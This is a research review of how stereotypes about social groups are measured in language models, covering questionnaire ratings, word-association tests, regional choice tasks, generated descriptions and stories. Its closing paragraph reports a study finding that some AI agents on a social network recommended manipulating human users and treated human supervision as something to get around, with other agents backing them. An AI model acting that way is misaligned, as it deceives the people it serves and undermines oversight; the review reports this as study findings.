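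The newest model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked first only for sociability on the three-level test. BERTweet, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained further on their own labelled sentences, was the most accurate on competence. Models often did worse when the instructions included worked examples, and some of the errors came from taking sarcasm literally. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores don't show the best that current models can do.

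The dataset is also a poor sample of stereotypes. Seventy per cent of the pairs concern Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or Barack Obama, and most of the posts come from a collection of arguments for and against politicians and causes. Ratings of trust and competence correlated at .67, even though mostly different people provided them. Writers tended to praise everything about people they supported and criticise everything about people they opposed, so a model could do well on most of the dataset just by detecting which side the writer was on. Among the exceptions was a post that compared Trump to Hitler, which raters gave the lowest score for trust but +2 for competence, much like the stereotypes of groups that people fear because they seem capable.

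### What people write and what they report

Even a method that scored every sentence perfectly would not reproduce survey ratings. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) compared survey ratings with texts for ten occupations. The ratings came from Nicolas and colleagues' study of free descriptions, and the texts included those descriptions, StereoSet sentences and Twitter posts. The researchers kept only Twitter posts from the United States and Canada in which an adjective followed the group's name, as in "lawyers are greedy". This cut the average number of posts per group from about 119,000 to 2,830.

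Scores for morality and status correlated with the survey at above .50 in every source. With only ten groups, a correlation has to reach about .65 to be statistically significant, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain. For sociability on Twitter, however, the correlation was negative. In the survey, people rated nurses as sociable and accountants as unsociable. On Twitter in 2022, many posts called nurses frustrated and tired because of the pandemic, and some called accountants "super fun", probably as a joke. The posts about nurses described how nurses were doing rather than what they are like.

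Survey respondents rated farmers as traditional and conservative, but people on Twitter seldom described them that way. People choose what to write about and know that others will read it. Some also write far more than others, so Fraser and colleagues removed posts by the most prolific users.

Text also contains stereotypes that rating scales leave out. People rated scientists as competent on the scales, but the texts also described scientists as male and awkward. Other posts and sentences sexualised nurses or claimed that bankers are Jewish, and one post accused the political left of believing the claim about bankers.

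Mohammad advises comparing scores across large amounts of text, never judging a single sentence by its words, and wording conclusions carefully. For example, if trust words become 20% more common in posts about a group, a researcher can report that increase but needs other evidence before saying that people trust the group more.

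## Asking language models to rate social groups

Researchers can also give a language model much the same questionnaire that psychologists give to people. The models' answers reproduce much of the pattern found in people's answers. For example, models tend to rate rich people as more competent than warm, and older people as more warm than competent. However, a model's ratings don't reliably predict its other behaviour. In a 2026 study of Chinese regions, they predicted some of the models' choices well and others hardly at all.

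### Filling in a blank

The earliest of these methods suited models that could not hold a conversation. In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by guessing missing words. The researchers gave them sentences such as "The [group] is ___" and measured how strongly the models linked each group to the 16 pairs of opposite traits in the ABC model, such as "poor" and "wealthy".

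The obvious measure is the probability the model gives to a trait in the blank, but two equally low probabilities can mean different things. A model may give the same low probability to "competent" in "Blind people are ___" and to "kind" in "Men are ___". Its training data probably contains far fewer sentences about blind people than about men, so a few new examples might change the first probability but not the second. Cao and colleagues designed their sensitivity test to capture this difference.

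The last layer of the model is a table of numbers, called weights, that it uses to score every word it knows as a possible ending. The sensitivity test finds the smallest change to these weights that would make a given trait the top-scoring word. The smaller the change, the closer the model already is to giving that answer. Some traits are common words that would need little change whatever the group, so the test makes the same calculation with the group's name left blank and compares the two:

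Association = −log(change needed with the group named ÷ change needed with the group left blank)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making "warm" the top word takes a change of 2 when the sentence is about a librarian and 4 when the group is blank. The association between "librarian" and "warm" is then −log(2/4), or 0.69. If making "cold" the top word takes a change of 6 for the librarian and 4 for the blank, its association is −log(6/4), or −0.41. Subtracting the second association from the first gives librarians a score of 1.10 towards the warm end of the scale.

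For comparison, Americans rated groups on the same traits, from 0 to 100, "as viewed by American society". The sensitivity test matched these ratings better than two earlier measures did, one based on probabilities and the other on word embeddings, but Cao and colleagues describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. They also found that BERT and RoBERTa needed different sentence templates to produce stereotypes that correlated with the human ratings. Choosing templates by how well their results match human ratings can make the agreement look better than it would with a template fixed in advance.

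### The 2002 questionnaire

With chatbots, researchers could ask the survey questions directly. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) gave the items from the 2002 survey to three models: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard. As in the survey, they asked how society views each group and said they were not interested in personal beliefs. They averaged ten runs of each model and divided the groups into five clusters, the number found in Study 2 of the 2002 survey.

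| Cluster in 2002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent than warm: Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | Splits them across three clusters | Keeps Asians, Jews and rich people together, and adds White people | Keeps all six together |
| More warm than competent: disabled people, older people, people with intellectual disabilities | Moves disabled people to the middle | Keeps only older people, and moves the other two to the low cluster | Splits them across two clusters, both warmer than competent |
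| Low on both: homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | Moves poor people to the middle | Keeps all three together | Keeps two together (the paper lists no cluster for welfare recipients) |
| High on both: Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | Keeps middle-class people, students and women | Keeps only middle-class people | Keeps four together (the paper lists no cluster for White people) |

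The models differed most from the survey respondents on the seven groups in the middle of the 2002 map. GPT-3.5 put Black people and Native Americans in the same cluster as homeless people, while Bard put Black people and gay men with older people. A model can therefore reproduce the theory's standard examples and still differ from the respondents on the groups that most often face prejudice.

The ten runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so their average does not combine the views of different people, as an average of ten respondents would. The study has no counterpart to the individual-level correlations in the human surveys, which were much weaker than the group-level correlations.

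For emotions and behaviour, Jeoung and colleagues used a longer prompt and about a hundred groups. All three models gave their highest pity and contempt ratings to the cluster low in both warmth and competence, much as students did in 2002, and their highest admiration ratings to the cluster high in both. The paper also reports high envy for one of the mixed clusters, but it describes that cluster as more warm than competent in one place and as the reverse in another, so the envy result cannot be used as evidence for or against the theory.

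The next table compares the models' group-level correlations with those from the 2007 American survey behind the BIAS map.

| Link | Americans, 2007 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and active help | .73 | .65 | .63 | .66 |
| Warmth and active harm | −.55 | −.44 | −.41 | −.23 |
| Competence and passive help | .77 | .81 | .60 | .61 |
| Competence and passive harm | −.68 | −.38 | −.51 | −.15 |
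| Contempt and active harm | .93 | .55 | .51 | .30 |
| Pity and active help | .51 | −.04 | −.07 | .24 |

The models reproduced the links between warmth and active help and between competence and passive help. Jeoung and colleagues say the second link contrasts with the human survey, but only because their table gives the 2007 figure as −.77 instead of .77. The links with harm were weaker, and for two of the models pity had almost no connection with help. Part of the difference between the models and the survey may arise because the 2007 survey used groups from the four corners of the warmth-competence map.

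### Ratings of China's regions

These models are now obsolete. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer ones: Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from China, and GPT-5.4, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from the United States. The groups were the residents of all 34 Chinese provincial-level regions, so the researchers could not pick groups to suit the theory.

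The researchers prompted each model in Chinese to rate its "default impression" of one region's residents on one trait at a time, from 1 to 5. The warmth traits were friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring, and the competence traits were capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition. This produced 272 ratings per model, each the average of five runs.

In all six models, regions that ranked higher on warmth tended to rank lower on competence. The correlations ranged from −.56 for Gemini to −.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. Gemini, for example, gave Hong Kong 3.38 for warmth and 4.65 for competence, and gave Tibet 4.25 for warmth and 2.75 for competence. As in the human surveys, a "cold" group can still score above the midpoint of the warmth scale.

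Most of these correlations are lower than any in Durante and colleagues' 37 human samples, where the lowest was −.19. The comparison is loose because those respondents rated many kinds of social group, such as the rich, the old and the unemployed. The European survey of EU nations is a closer parallel, since it also found that places seen as more competent were seen as less warm. Di and colleagues call the pattern human-like, but they did not survey people in China, so their study cannot show that Chinese people see the regions the same way.

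The competence ratings fit the Stereotype Content Model's claim that higher-status groups are seen as more competent. Across the 31 mainland regions, they had an average correlation of .81 with total economic output (GDP) and .68 with income per person. The correlations for warmth were −.33 and −.31. The study did not measure whether the language models treated any region as a competitor, so it did not test the claim that groups seen as competitors are rated less warm.

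The six models agreed closely, with average correlations of .88 for competence and .76 for warmth. People also agree more about a group's status than about its warmth, but they disagree about warmth far more than the models do. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a shared stereotype than agreement between people, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

### From ratings to choices

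Di and colleagues then gave the same models nine tasks, three each on education, work and social life, that involved choosing between two people who differed only in their region. In one task, the model had to recommend one of two equally qualified students for an exchange programme, and in another it had to pick a long-term romantic partner. In each task, the models compared every pair of regions in both orders, which came to 10,098 comparisons per model. A region's score is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the person from that region.

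The researchers compared both the ratings and the choices with economic statistics, but they did not test whether the ratings predicted the choices. Their published scores for each region make that test possible, and the table shows three correlations calculated from them. With 34 regions, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be statistically significant.

| Model | Competence rating and being picked for a prestigious job | Trustworthiness rating and being picked as trustworthy | Competence rating and being picked as trustworthy |
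|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | .75 | −.02 | .38 |
| GLM-5.2 | .77 | .49 | .44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | .88 | −.12 | .65 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | .73 | .12 | .09 |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | −.11 | .62 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | .73 | .33 | .52 |

Competence ratings predicted very well which of two people a model would pick as the likelier lawyer, physician or executive. Trustworthiness ratings mostly did not predict which person it would pick as the "more trustworthy individual" to handle an important matter. GPT-5.4 gave Beijing and Henan its lowest trustworthiness rating, 3.0, yet it picked the person from Beijing in 97% of comparisons and the person from Henan in 6%. It rated Tibet 4.1 and picked the Tibetan candidate in 15%. In four of the six models, competence ratings predicted the trust choices better than trustworthiness ratings did. The phrase "important matter" may have led the models to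 choose based on ability, even though the prompt described the candidates as equally able.

The job result is less alarming than it may seem, because the prompt asked who was "more likely" to hold a certain job, not whom to hire. Someone from Shanghai may really be more likely to be a financial analyst than someone from Tibet. The combined score for work is even harder to interpret, because it counts being picked as a cleaner or a courier the same as being picked as a professor. Qwen picked people from Henan for low-prestige jobs in 97% of comparisons, which raised Henan's score.

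The choices also cannot show how strong a preference is. Each prompt required the model to select somebody, even if the two candidates seemed equal, so a weak but consistent preference would produce the same scores as a strong one. If a model ranked all 34 regions with perfect consistency, the top region would score 1, the bottom one 0, and the standard deviation would be .30. The standard deviations in the study were between .21 and .30, which is strong evidence that the models had consistent rankings, but does not measure how much the region would matter if the candidates also differed in their grades or experience.

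One set of scores looks suspicious. When Qwen had to choose a partner for a joint project, its choices followed the order in which the paper lists the regions almost exactly, with a rank correlation of .96. Beijing, listed first, won 97% of its comparisons, and Taiwan, listed last, won 3%. This pattern could reflect a real preference or a flaw in how the study presented the pairs or counted the answers. The study tested each pair in both orders, which was meant to rule out such a flaw.

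### Models that pass direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 looked almost free of bias on standard tests but still made biased associations. When a question about two people gave too little information to answer, 98% of GPT-4's responses noted this. It also overwhelmingly rejected blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai and colleagues compare this pattern to that of people who sincerely support equality but still associate some groups with bad things.

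They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and researchers measure how quickly they do it. A model's speed says little about its associations, so the new version looks at the pairings themselves. The prompt gives two group words, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of other words, and asks the model to put one of the group words next to each. The score is:

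Bias = (share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and gave "boy" seven, five of them sciences. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

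The researchers gave eight models a word-association test between December 2023 and May 2024, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Averaged over the models, the results showed a bias on 19 of the 21. The researchers then wrote decision tasks based on the same associations. In one, GPT-4 had to describe a young married couple, Ben and Julia, and say which of them should lead a workshop on management and which one on weddings. It tended to assign the management workshop to Ben and the wedding workshop to Julia. The decisions also showed a bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but it was weaker than in the word test.

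GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it was forced to choose. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. This suggests that the forced choices in the regional study also revealed more bias than separate assessments of each candidate would have.

Stronger associations went with more biased decisions. The odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 on the word test as at a score of 0. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the decisions were designed to mirror the word lists, so its first answer may have influenced its second. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tasks may limit how well the result applies to ordinary use. They also warn against comparing the scores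 with human ones or taking "implicit" to mean that a model has an unconscious mind.

The regional study suggests that a similar gap persists in newer models. Claude-Sonnet-5 would have seemed the least biased of the six models from ratings alone, because its ratings of the regions varied least, but its choices were among the most sharply divided. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

### Whose view an answer gives

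A claim that a model holds a stereotype is incomplete unless it specifies the target group, the attribute, the group whose view it is, and the context. "The model thinks older people are incompetent" leaves out the last two. It could mean that the model's answers describe what Americans think, or that its advice to an employer would be against hiring a 60-year-old. People who audit a model, meaning they check it systematically for bias, need to settle these points before writing prompts.

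| Test | Target group | Attribute | Whose view | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2002 questionnaire in Jeoung and colleagues | American social groups | Warmth and competence traits | American society's | None |
| Regional ratings in Di and colleagues | Residents of 34 regions | Eight traits | The model's "default impression" | None |
| Regional choices in the same study | One person from each of two regions | Suitability, likely job, trustworthiness | Mostly the model's own | Education, work, social life |
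| Word test in Bai and colleagues | 21 pairs of categories | Good and bad words, school subjects and so on | Unspecified | None |

The third column of answers, on whose view the answer gives, causes the most trouble. A model's answer that Americans see welfare recipients as incompetent may be an accurate report of American opinion. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) defends asking about society on the grounds that human surveys do the same, and that a model's associations come from many writers rather than one. These are good reasons to use the question as a measure of cultural stereotypes, but they don't make the answer evidence that the model shares them. A model also needs some information about stereotypes to recognise them in people's writing.

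Models can also respond with facts about a group when asked for society's opinion of it. When Jeoung and colleagues asked Bard how economically successful society thinks nurses are, and why, it cited their median salary and the expected growth in nursing jobs. Those figures describe nurses' actual position, not how Americans see it.

A model's ratings can change depending on whose perspective it is told to take. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate Straattaal, a way of speaking common among young people in Dutch cities, and another variety of Dutch. Prompts told the model to answer as a member of the group that speaks Straattaal, as an outsider, or as neither. Most models gave stereotypical ratings overall, with especially large differences for social class. Qwen3-30B reversed the stereotype on five of six attributes,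 but seems to have done so mainly when answering as an insider, since its other answers were roughly neutral.

None of these studies asked the same model for both society's view and its own view of the same groups, to compare knowledge of stereotypes with endorsement of them. Findor et al. and Kotzur et al. made that comparison with people and found differences. It would be easy to run with a model but hard to interpret, because companies train their chatbots to avoid expressing prejudice, and an unprejudiced "own view" might reflect only that training. A model's choices between people are better evidence of how it would treat them, provided that the prompt doesn't simply ask it to guess who is more likely to do something.

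### The survey in the training data

The 2002 article and the many studies that followed it are online, so a model's training data may include the results of the survey it is answering. Researchers use rating studies to detect everyday stereotypes in the training data. If the model instead reproduced a memorised table of results, its ratings would seem to confirm the theory independently when they only repeated published findings.

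StereoMap is especially open to contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, because it used the survey's own groups and nearly its own wording. Bard's cluster of competent but less warm groups had the same six members as the 2002 cluster. But Bard gave the cluster an average warmth of 2.36, far below the survey's 3.23, so it was not copying the numbers. Bard may have learned the grouping from summaries of the theory, or picked up the same stereotypes from ordinary text. Neither Jeoung and colleagues nor Di and colleagues checked for contamination.

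Memorisation is less of a concern for the regional study, which used its own list of regions and its own set of traits. Cao and colleagues had better protection because they collected new human ratings after BERT and RoBERTa had been trained. The moderate agreement they found therefore cannot come from memorising those ratings. Researchers could test current models in the same way, using a survey carried out after training ended. They could also describe an invented group to a model, as Caprariello and colleagues did to students, and see whether it infers competence from status and coldness from competition.

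### Refusals and flat ratings

Some models refuse to rate some groups, most often those whose ratings would be most revealing. Bard refused nearly every question about poor Black people, while text-davinci-003 refused at most 5% of the questions about any group. Leaving out the groups that a model refuses to rate can make the model look less prejudiced, and makes correlations across groups hard to compare between models.

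How to treat a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal is missing data in a study of what a model has learned about society, but *FairI Tales*, a 2025 test of stereotypes in Indian contexts, counts it as the ideal response.

With refusal as a third option, a model answering at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time. The models tested in *FairI Tales* chose it in more than half of cases on average, with the highest rates for caste and religion. Larger models were no less likely to choose it, and some did so in as many as 79% of cases. In Bai and colleagues' study, models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word tests, so a model can refuse a pointed question but still answer a more indirect one.

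A model can also avoid the question by giving every group a similar score. Such ratings might mean that the model has weak stereotypes or that its training taught it to stay near the middle of the scale, and the ratings alone cannot show which. Asking the model to choose between two groups, instead of rating each one, removes the safe middle answer, but also the option of saying that the groups are equal. Claude-Sonnet-5 gave mild ratings but sharply divided choices, which suggests that its training explains the mild ratings, although forced choices exaggerate small preferences.

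### Wording and language

Jeoung and colleagues tested their long prompt by removing the instructions, the step-by-step questions, or both. Scores for the same group typically varied by about 9% of their average, or roughly 0.3 points for a group rated 3. That is small compared with the gap between homeless people and professionals, but large enough to move a group from the edge of one cluster into another. On the original questionnaire, Bard rated older people clearly higher on warmth than on competence. With the long prompt and a longer list of groups, the cluster containing older people scored 3.51 for warmth and 3.55 for competence. The prompt and the list both changed, so either could explain the difference.

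In the regional study, Di and colleagues repeated the ratings in English. The regions ranked similarly in both languages, with correlations of at least .75 for every model, but the level of the scores was less stable. GLM-5.2's average fell by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence when the prompt was in English. A researcher who had tested GLM in English and another model in Chinese might have concluded that GLM rated Chinese people less favorably, when most of the difference came from the language of the prompt. Comparing groups within one model and one prompt is therefore safer than comparing a single group's score across models, and repeating the test with several wordings is safer still.

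## What language models write about groups

Researchers can also ask language models to describe groups in their own words, as they do with people. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because people are more likely to ask a chatbot for a story than for a rating out of five. Warmth and competence are the most common topics in these descriptions, but more than a third of the content is about neither. Chatbots' descriptions are mostly positive, and much of the stereotyping is in what they mention.

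### Fifty words for each group

*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, by Gandalf Nicolas and Aylin Caliskan, provides a baseline from three older models: GPT-3.5 (then the free version of ChatGPT), Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers used 1,366 terms for 87 American social categories, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people. For each term, they asked the models for 50 single words that most Americans would think describe such people.

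The researchers first had a computer sort ChatGPT's words into clusters by meaning. Two clusters scored best on six statistical criteria and 59 scored best on five, and they chose 59 for more detail. Most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as religion, wealth or poor health, but two grouped words only by their form, such as starting with "un". The themes largely matched the 14 topics from the earlier study of people's free descriptions, so the researchers used the existing dictionaries for the rest of the analysis.

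The dictionaries covered 93.5% of ChatGPT's responses, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for ChatGPT and Mixtral, and 63% for Llama 3. Status, beliefs, appearance and emotions made up much of the rest. An audit limited to warmth and competence would miss much of what the models write. For example, many of ChatGPT's words for heterosexual people were about being normal, and many of its words for poor people were about emotions.

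The researchers averaged each topic's share of the words over all the groups. The models' averages correlated at between .94 and .96 with those from 797 people. So models and people raise the same topics overall, but not necessarily about the same groups. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) compared ChatGPT with 1,790 Americans term by term. The share of words about warmth correlated at only .44, and the share about competence at only .50. About eleven people described each term, so random variation in their answers explains some of the difference.

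The number of words requested also affects the result. Sociability accounted for 7.8% of the models' first words and 17.5% of their fiftieth, while words about ability tended to come early. People show the same pattern. A study that asked for five words would therefore find a smaller share of words about sociability than one that asked for fifty, although the other topics changed too little to alter their ranking much.

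### Positive words and safety training

The models resembled people less closely in direction, meaning whether their words were high or low on each dimension. The table gives averages over all groups, from −1 (every word low) to 1 (every word high). High scores mean conservative for beliefs and unusual for deviance.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | .48 | .48 | .52 | .44 |
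| Ability | .25 | .55 | .67 | .23 |
| Status | .17 | .28 | .31 | .10 |
| Beliefs | .00 | .05 | .01 | .25 |
| Sociability | −.02 | .28 | .45 | −.14 |
| Morality | −.09 | .30 | .45 | −.14 |
| Deviance | −.52 | .59 | .57 | .37 |
| Health | −.75 | −.40 | −.50 | −.56 |

The correlations with people were .56 for ChatGPT and .60 for Mixtral and Llama 3. Deviance accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the published averages correlate at .92 for ChatGPT, .85 for Mixtral and .93 for Llama 3. People's words about deviance leaned towards "average", while the models' leaned towards "unique". That may be a real difference, but since the reversal is so complete in all three models, the two datasets could also have scored deviance differently.

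The models differed more clearly in how favourable their descriptions were. On a scale of overall valence from −1 to 1, ChatGPT averaged .19 and Mixtral .26, while Llama 3 averaged −.03, which was not significantly different from neutral. ChatGPT and Mixtral were chat models, which companies train further to follow instructions and, in ChatGPT's case, to give answers that human raters prefer. Llama 3 was a base model without that extra training. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that the extra training and other safeguards made the chat models more positive.

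This is plausible, but the three models also came from different companies and were trained on different text, and the researchers had to reword the prompt for Llama 3 as an unfinished sentence. A better test would compare the base and chat versions of one model. The researchers used the chat version of Llama 3 for a different question, but report no word lists from it.

Newer evidence on refusals fits their explanation. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested prompts that paired a group with either negative words, such as "criminal", or positive ones, such as "refined". For race, models refused 13.6% of the negative prompts and 3.4% of the positive ones. For social class and language, the two rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Safeguards that work this way would remove insults about some groups but leave the positive part of a mixed stereotype.

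A positive average can also hide differences between groups. ChatGPT's descriptions of poor people were more negative than its descriptions of rich people on most dimensions. It returned only warnings when asked about Black people, so the researchers had to leave that group out of the ChatGPT analysis.

### What a description is about

Groups that match on direction can still differ in representativeness, the share of a description that concerns each dimension. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but they describe nurses mostly by their warmth and doctors mostly by their competence. These short lists are invented:

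| Group | Description | Share about warmth | Share about competence | Direction on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Kind, caring, friendly, skilled | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| Doctors | Skilled, clever, confident, kind | 25% | 75% | 1 |

Nicolas and Caliskan looked for the same pattern in ChatGPT and in SBERT, a model that produces embeddings. For SBERT, they took the 50 words closest to each group's name. Direction was only weakly related to representativeness. In ChatGPT's lists, it explained about 5% of the variation in the share of warmth words and 6% in the share of competence words. It explained even less in SBERT's lists.

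Surnames are a clear example. ChatGPT's competence words were almost all favourable for both Hispanic (.93) and White (.88) surnames, but they made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White ones. Other examples are weaker. For instance, the paper treats men and women as similar in warmth direction because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .056), even though it was a full standard deviation.

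The researchers then tested whether direction and representativeness each help predict ChatGPT's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how favourably American society views a group. The direction of warmth and competence explained 14% of the variation in these ratings. Adding representativeness, the share of words about each dimension, raised this to 20%. It rose to 32% when the statistical model also let direction count for more on dimensions that took up more of the description. For Americans' own answers to the same question, these steps raised the variation explained from 17% to 23% and then 32%.

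Simple arithmetic helps explain the last improvement. If a list of N words has p words that place the group high on a dimension and n that place it low, then:

Direction × share = (p − n) ÷ (p + n) × (p + n) ÷ N = (p − n) ÷ N

The result is the net share of high words in the whole list. The direction score is 1 whether a list of 50 words has one kind word or 20, although one is weak evidence of a group's reputation and 20 are much stronger evidence.

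The paper calls ChatGPT's answer the model's "internal" evaluation, but the question was about American society, so the answer may only describe public opinion.

### Age in GPT-4o

Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, asked GPT-4o to describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The prompt did not mention society or stereotypes. They collected 100 answers for each age, then scored each sentence for warmth and competence with sentence embeddings and, as a second measure, counted dictionary words.

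GPT-4o's descriptions of people fell into three sets: ages 10 and 20, ages 30 to 50, and ages 60 and over. Its descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were much more alike (similarity scores of .73 to .90) than those of people aged 30 to 50 (.21 to .53).

In GPT-4o's descriptions, competence was highest at age 30 and fell steadily from age 60. Warmth was lowest at ages 10 and 20, peaked at 40 and then declined slightly. The descriptions matched only part of the usual stereotype of older people as warm but incompetent, because older people appeared warmer than the young but not warmer than the middle-aged.

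The word counts suggest that the fall in competence was mostly about assertiveness. Positive words for assertiveness fell from 9.6% of all words at age 10 to 2.8% at age 90, while positive words for ability made up about 8.5% at both ages. A single competence score would have hidden this difference. GPT-4o called older people wise and resilient, but also less ambitious and set in their ways. Some of the drop in assertiveness may be accurate, because many people do become less ambitious after they retire, but the study had no human descriptions or personality data for comparison.

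Ten-year-olds received 269 negative morality words, far more than any other age, partly because of an error in the dictionary scoring. GPT-4o often mentioned children's "play", which was counted as negative because the word can also mean to deceive. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), automatic warmth and competence scores for model-written summaries of people's life stories did not exactly match ratings by psychology experts, although both indicated more negative portrayals of Black people and men.

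The pattern can also change with the task. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages that models wrote for particular age groups. GPT-4o's messages linked competence most strongly with seniors, the reverse of its personality descriptions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large linked it most strongly with people of working age. In all three models, warmth was strongest for people late in their working lives. Hong and Choi's results are therefore good evidence of how GPT-4o answered one neutral prompt, but not of how it writes about older people in general.

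### Stereotypes in stories

Stories can contain stereotypes that warmth and competence scores barely reflect. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) studied seven groups, including women, gay men, and bisexual and nonbinary people. They asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2) to answer the usual rating questions and provide keywords. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated the groups in a similar pattern to the human participants, but more favourably.

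The researchers then had the models write character descriptions and stories. The scores for these texts matched the human survey less consistently, but the plots were often about suffering. A nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers condemned a bisexual one as a threat to their morals. These portrayals are sympathetic, but they define the characters by their hardship. The scoring method counted "brave" and "resilient" as signs of competence, although these words allude to discrimination, so it could score hardship as praise.

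Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, applied a different method to much newer models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4. They gave 23 models prompts that fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and left the models to fill in the rest. This produced about 650,000 stories in ten languages. The researchers then looked for pairs of characteristics that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

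Lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

If 3% of all characters worked in finance but 9% of Jewish characters did, for example, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, and asked 247 people in the UK whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the raters judged harmful, about 15% of all the associations found. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 linked nonbinary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The newest models score almost perfectly on standard tests that ask them to recognise a stereotype, so those tests are a poor guide to what the models write.

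The stories also depended on the prompt. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

This method needs no dictionary of stereotype words, and it can find stereotypes nobody thought to ask about. But lift does not measure how common a portrayal is, because a trait that rises from 1% to 2% of characters has the same lift as one that rises from 30% to 60%. The study shows that stereotypes still appear in free text from models newer than those of 2024. However, Le Jeune and colleagues did not score the stories for warmth or competence, so the study cannot show whether these models still follow the pattern in the Stereotype Content Model.

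### How AI agents describe humans

In all these studies, researchers asked for the descriptions. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, instead analysed posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act with some independence). The data, exported in April 2026, contained 1.08 million posts, and 103,408 agents had posted or commented.

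The researchers searched for sentences that made general claims about humans, such as "humans are …" or "why do humans always …?" They left out sentences that mentioned only "people", because agents often used that word for other agents. They found 17,343 candidate sentences in 14,729 posts, about 1.4% of all posts.

The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to check whether each sentence generalised about humans, and to label each generalisation by dimension (morality, friendliness, competence, autonomy or "other") and as positive, neutral or negative. They had added autonomy, meaning how far humans direct their own lives, to the usual dimensions. On a sample of 280 sentences, GPT-5.1's labels matched the majority of three human coders 90% of the time on whether a sentence was a generalisation, and 76% of the time on its dimension.

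Of the sentences that GPT-5.1 accepted, 5,248 belonged to the four evaluative dimensions. Each figure below is a percentage of those 5,248.

| Dimension | All | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5 | 53.4 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Autonomy | 13.2 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Morality | 9.2 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Friendliness | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Over half of these judgements described humans as lacking competence, typically as slow, forgetful or unable to check what machines do. Morality and friendliness, the two parts of warmth, together made up only 18%. Most of the generalisations overall were not insults. Another 5,695 sentences fell under "other", and 85% of those were neutral remarks about what humans believe, how they live or what they are.

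The researchers' search and coding methods probably affected the balance. Some of their search patterns matched negations, such as "humans do not …", and 38% of the generalisations found this way were negative about competence, compared with 23% of those found through plain statements. They also instructed GPT-5.1 to code neutral claims about what humans believe as "other" instead of competence. With different rules, judgements about competence might have made up a smaller share of the evaluative judgements, or been less negative.

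A small number of posts went beyond complaints and recommended manipulating human users or described human supervision as something to get around. Other agents sometimes replied in support. Xu and colleagues found these posts by searching for hostility, so the posts do not show how common it is.

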